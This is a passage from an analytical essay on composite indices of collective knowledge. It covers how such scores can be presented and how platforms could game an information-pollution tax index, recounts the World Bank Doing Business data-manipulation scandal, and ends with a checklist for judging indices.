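The office can also choose something between a bare score and a bare table. Here are four options for the same data.

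| Form | What the office prints for 2026 | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a range | Index 0.547, up 0.013. Across 12 versions, the change runs from −0.130 to +0.034. | Nobody knows, but a big decline is more likely than a big improvement. |
| Profile | Reliable reading 0.58 (down 0.12), low hostility 0.60 (up 0.10), trust 0.46 (up 0.06) | Reading got worse and the rest got better. Trust is the weakest part. |
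| Index with a floor of 60 percent on reliable reading | Index 0, down from 0.533 | The country's collective knowledge has collapsed. |
| Statement | Reliable reading fell by 12 points. The gap in feeling between parties shrank by 10 degrees. Trust in the news rose by 6 points. | The picture is mixed. |

The range shows that the result is uncertain, but it gives a misleading picture of how the results are spread. Its lower end comes from versions with narrower goalposts, which magnify every change in reliable reading. In the six versions that use the 0–100 scales, the change runs from −0.020 to +0.034, and a reader would lean towards seeing an improvement. The office would do better to say that the verdict depends mainly on the weight given to reliable reading relative to trust.

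A reader of a profile can rely on the direction of each change but not on the comparison between the parts. Trust looks weakest only because all three scales run from 0 to 100. With the narrower goalposts, reliable reading scores 0.27 and trust 0.52, so reading looks weakest.

The floor draws attention to the loss that the average hid, but it hides all other changes. The index would be 0 whether reliable reading recovered to 59 percent the next year or fell to 45. The office could instead print the ordinary score with a warning that reliable reading is below the minimum.

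The statement needs no goalposts or weights, and it lets the office report that trust rose without calling the rise good. However, it gives newspapers no headline figure, a press officer can quote only the favourable half, and with 31 indicators it would fill a page. For three indicators it seems the best of the four, especially if the office adds the break-even point, which is that the country improved overall only for people who value a point of reliable reading at less than 1.33 points of each of the other two.

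### When the score becomes a target

Once money or reputation depends on a score, people look for the easiest way to improve it. Ravallion describes a cabinet minister whose president told him to quickly improve the country's low rank in Doing Business, the World Bank's index of how easy it is to run a company. The minister picked the key indicators and made a few simple legal changes, and the rank improved markedly. He readily admitted that the country's development was unlikely to benefit. Such efforts can also do harm. Critics of the same index argued that it rewarded countries for simplifying business registration without accounting for the benefits of registration.

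Zhang and Zhang propose to tie a tax on low-quality content directly to their Information Pollution Index (IPI), where lower is better. The tax changes every period:

new tax = old tax + η × (IPI − target) / target

Here η sets how fast the tax responds. Suppose the target is 0.40, η is 5 percentage points and the index is 0.528. The tax then rises by 5 × 0.128/0.40 = 1.6 points. If the index stays at 0.528, the tax rises by another 1.6 points in every later period, and the formula has no upper limit.

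Producers pay this tax, but the platform that shows their content takes a share of the revenue, so it loses money when they produce less. The platform also holds most of the data behind the index. It could lower all four parts of the measured index without removing a single low-quality post:

- **Pollution density** is 0.60 if 60 million of 100 million impressions are low-quality. The platform can add 50 million impressions of harmless filler, such as weather cards between posts, and the share drops to 60/150 = 0.40. Users still see all 60 million.
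- **Welfare loss**, measured by complaints per impression, drops by a third with the same filler, say from 0.45 to 0.30. The platform could cut it further by hiding the complaint button, or by filing reports of fraud under a milder heading.
- **Decay of trust** was 0.60 in the earlier example, where 8 percent of users left after seeing a lot of low-quality content and 5 percent after seeing little. If the platform spreads the same content more evenly and the rates become 7 and 6 percent, it drops to 0.20. With two groups of equal size, just as many users leave.
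- **Technology risk** is 1 − 60/95 = 0.37 if detectors are right 95 percent of the time on old AI material and 60 percent on new. A platform that makes the leading detector could train it on the public test set. If accuracy there rose to 76 percent, the figure would drop to 0.20, even if the detector did no better on anything outside the test.

| | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution density | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
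| Welfare loss | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Decay of trust | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Technology risk | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Index | | 0.528 | 0.295 |
| Change in the tax (percentage points) | | +1.6 | −1.3 |

The index is now below its target, so the government cuts the tax.

Zhang and Zhang do expect people to react to policy. They designed the rule because a fixed tax would push producers towards new technology and soon be set at the wrong level. But a rule that responds only to the measured index can't correct for changes in how a platform produces the measurements. Zhang and Zhang call data quality assurance essential, and a regulator would have to do much of it without the platform's help. It could draw its own sample of what users see, and count low-quality impressions per user instead of their share of all impressions, so that adding filler wouldn't change the result. It could also keep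 the test set for detectors secret, though outsiders then couldn't check the results.

The rule has another fault, which would remain even with honest data. The same paper's formula sets the ideal tax equal to the harm done by one more unit of low-quality content. Under the index rule, producers whose output had not increased would still pay more whenever detectors fell behind the newest AI models.

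### How the World Bank's Doing Business index ended

The World Bank's Doing Business index shows how problems can arise inside the organisation that publishes a score. The index averaged each country's ranks on ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes. Ravallion cites an evaluation that found 2,200 changes to data posted in 2007, which moved 48 countries by ten places or more. In 2013 an independent panel urged the Bank to drop the overall ranking (Politi, 2013, *Panel urges World Bank to drop country rankings from 'doing business'*), but the Bank kept it.

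In June 2020, people inside the World Bank reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank published corrections for four countries that December (World Bank, 2020). China should have fallen to 85th place in the 2018 edition instead of staying at 78th, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should not have been the top improver, and Azerbaijan should have been among the top ten.

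The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They found that Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their country's rank while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. China's regulations had improved, but its neighbours in the ranking had improved more, so the final draft ranked it 85th.

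Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have moved China up to 70th place. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team next considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging them, but that change would have helped other countries too.

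Finally, a small group looked for individual data points that somebody could reasonably question, and changed three. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had the same law, so a more generous reading would not affect other countries. The three changes added almost a point to China's score, which moved it up seven places to 78th, its rank the year before.

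The investigators concluded that pressure from Georgieva and from Kim's aides had played a key role, though they found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*.

For the 2020 edition, the investigators found that a senior official had told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top of the list of improvers. When Jordan's data turned out to be correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The same official had the team disregard three of Azerbaijan's reforms.

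Machen and colleagues also explain why nobody stopped these changes. Many of the data-handling rules were unwritten, so employees couldn't point to one that a manager was breaking, and most of those interviewed feared retaliation. The Bank also sold advice to governments, some of it on how to do better in Doing Business, which created the impression that countries could pay for a higher rank.

A sensitivity test would not have caught any of this, because every version of the index would have used the altered figures. A public log of late changes to the data might have exposed the problem.

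Pressure also came from outside the Bank. The panel of economists that reviewed the method in *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021) heard of "multiple cases" in which governments had pressured the lawyers and accountants who supplied the data, BusinessWorld reported. In the Oman Observer's *After the 'Doing Business' annual report* (2021), the panel's chair, Mauricio Cárdenas, blamed the focus on rankings and the lack of access to the data. The panel recommended that the Bank stop ranking countries. Two weeks later, on 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) ended the report altogether.

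Its successor, Business Ready, publishes scores for each topic. "We actually don't even use the word rank in the report," a World Bank director told Reuters. Journalists can still sort the scores into a ranking, so the new safeguards probably matter more than leaving out the word "rank". The World Bank's *More about us* lists these safeguards as restricted access to the data, version control, audit trails and public data.

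A national index of collective knowledge would face similar pressure. The government in power would care about the trend, news outlets would care about their ratings, and platforms would supply some of the data. The office would need to write its rules for late changes before the first edition, because rules written during a dispute would not be credible.

### A checklist for readers

A reader can apply these ten items to any index of this kind. The last column gives honest answers for the office's original index.

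| Item | What the publisher should state | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Which decisions the index should inform, and which it should not | To start a discussion, not to set taxes or limits on AI |
| 2. Direction of each indicator | Whether a rise counts as good, and why | More reliable reading, a smaller gap between parties and more trust all count as good. The last is doubtful if people trust unreliable outlets. |
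| 3. Goalposts | The values that count as 0 and 1, and when the publisher chose them | 0 and 100 for all three |
| 4. Exchange rates | How much of one indicator makes up for a loss on another, in the original units | One point of reliable reading equals one degree of hostility or one point of trust |
| 5. Averaging rule | Whether a gain can always make up for a loss | Arithmetic mean, so it always can |
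| 6. Range | How the result changes under other defensible choices | The index rises in six versions and falls in six |
| 7. Main cause of the range | Which choice matters most | The weights, above all reliable reading against trust |
| 8. Components | Every indicator in its original units, with margins of error | Reliable reading 70 to 58 percent, party gap 50 to 40 degrees (±2.6), trust 40 to 46 percent (±4.3). Errors in the outlet ratings are unknown. |
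| 9. Basis for attributing change to AI | The comparison that shows what would have happened without AI, or with less of it | None |
| 10. Revision policy | Who may change data or methods, and where readers can find the old figures | A public log of every change, with the old and new series side by side |
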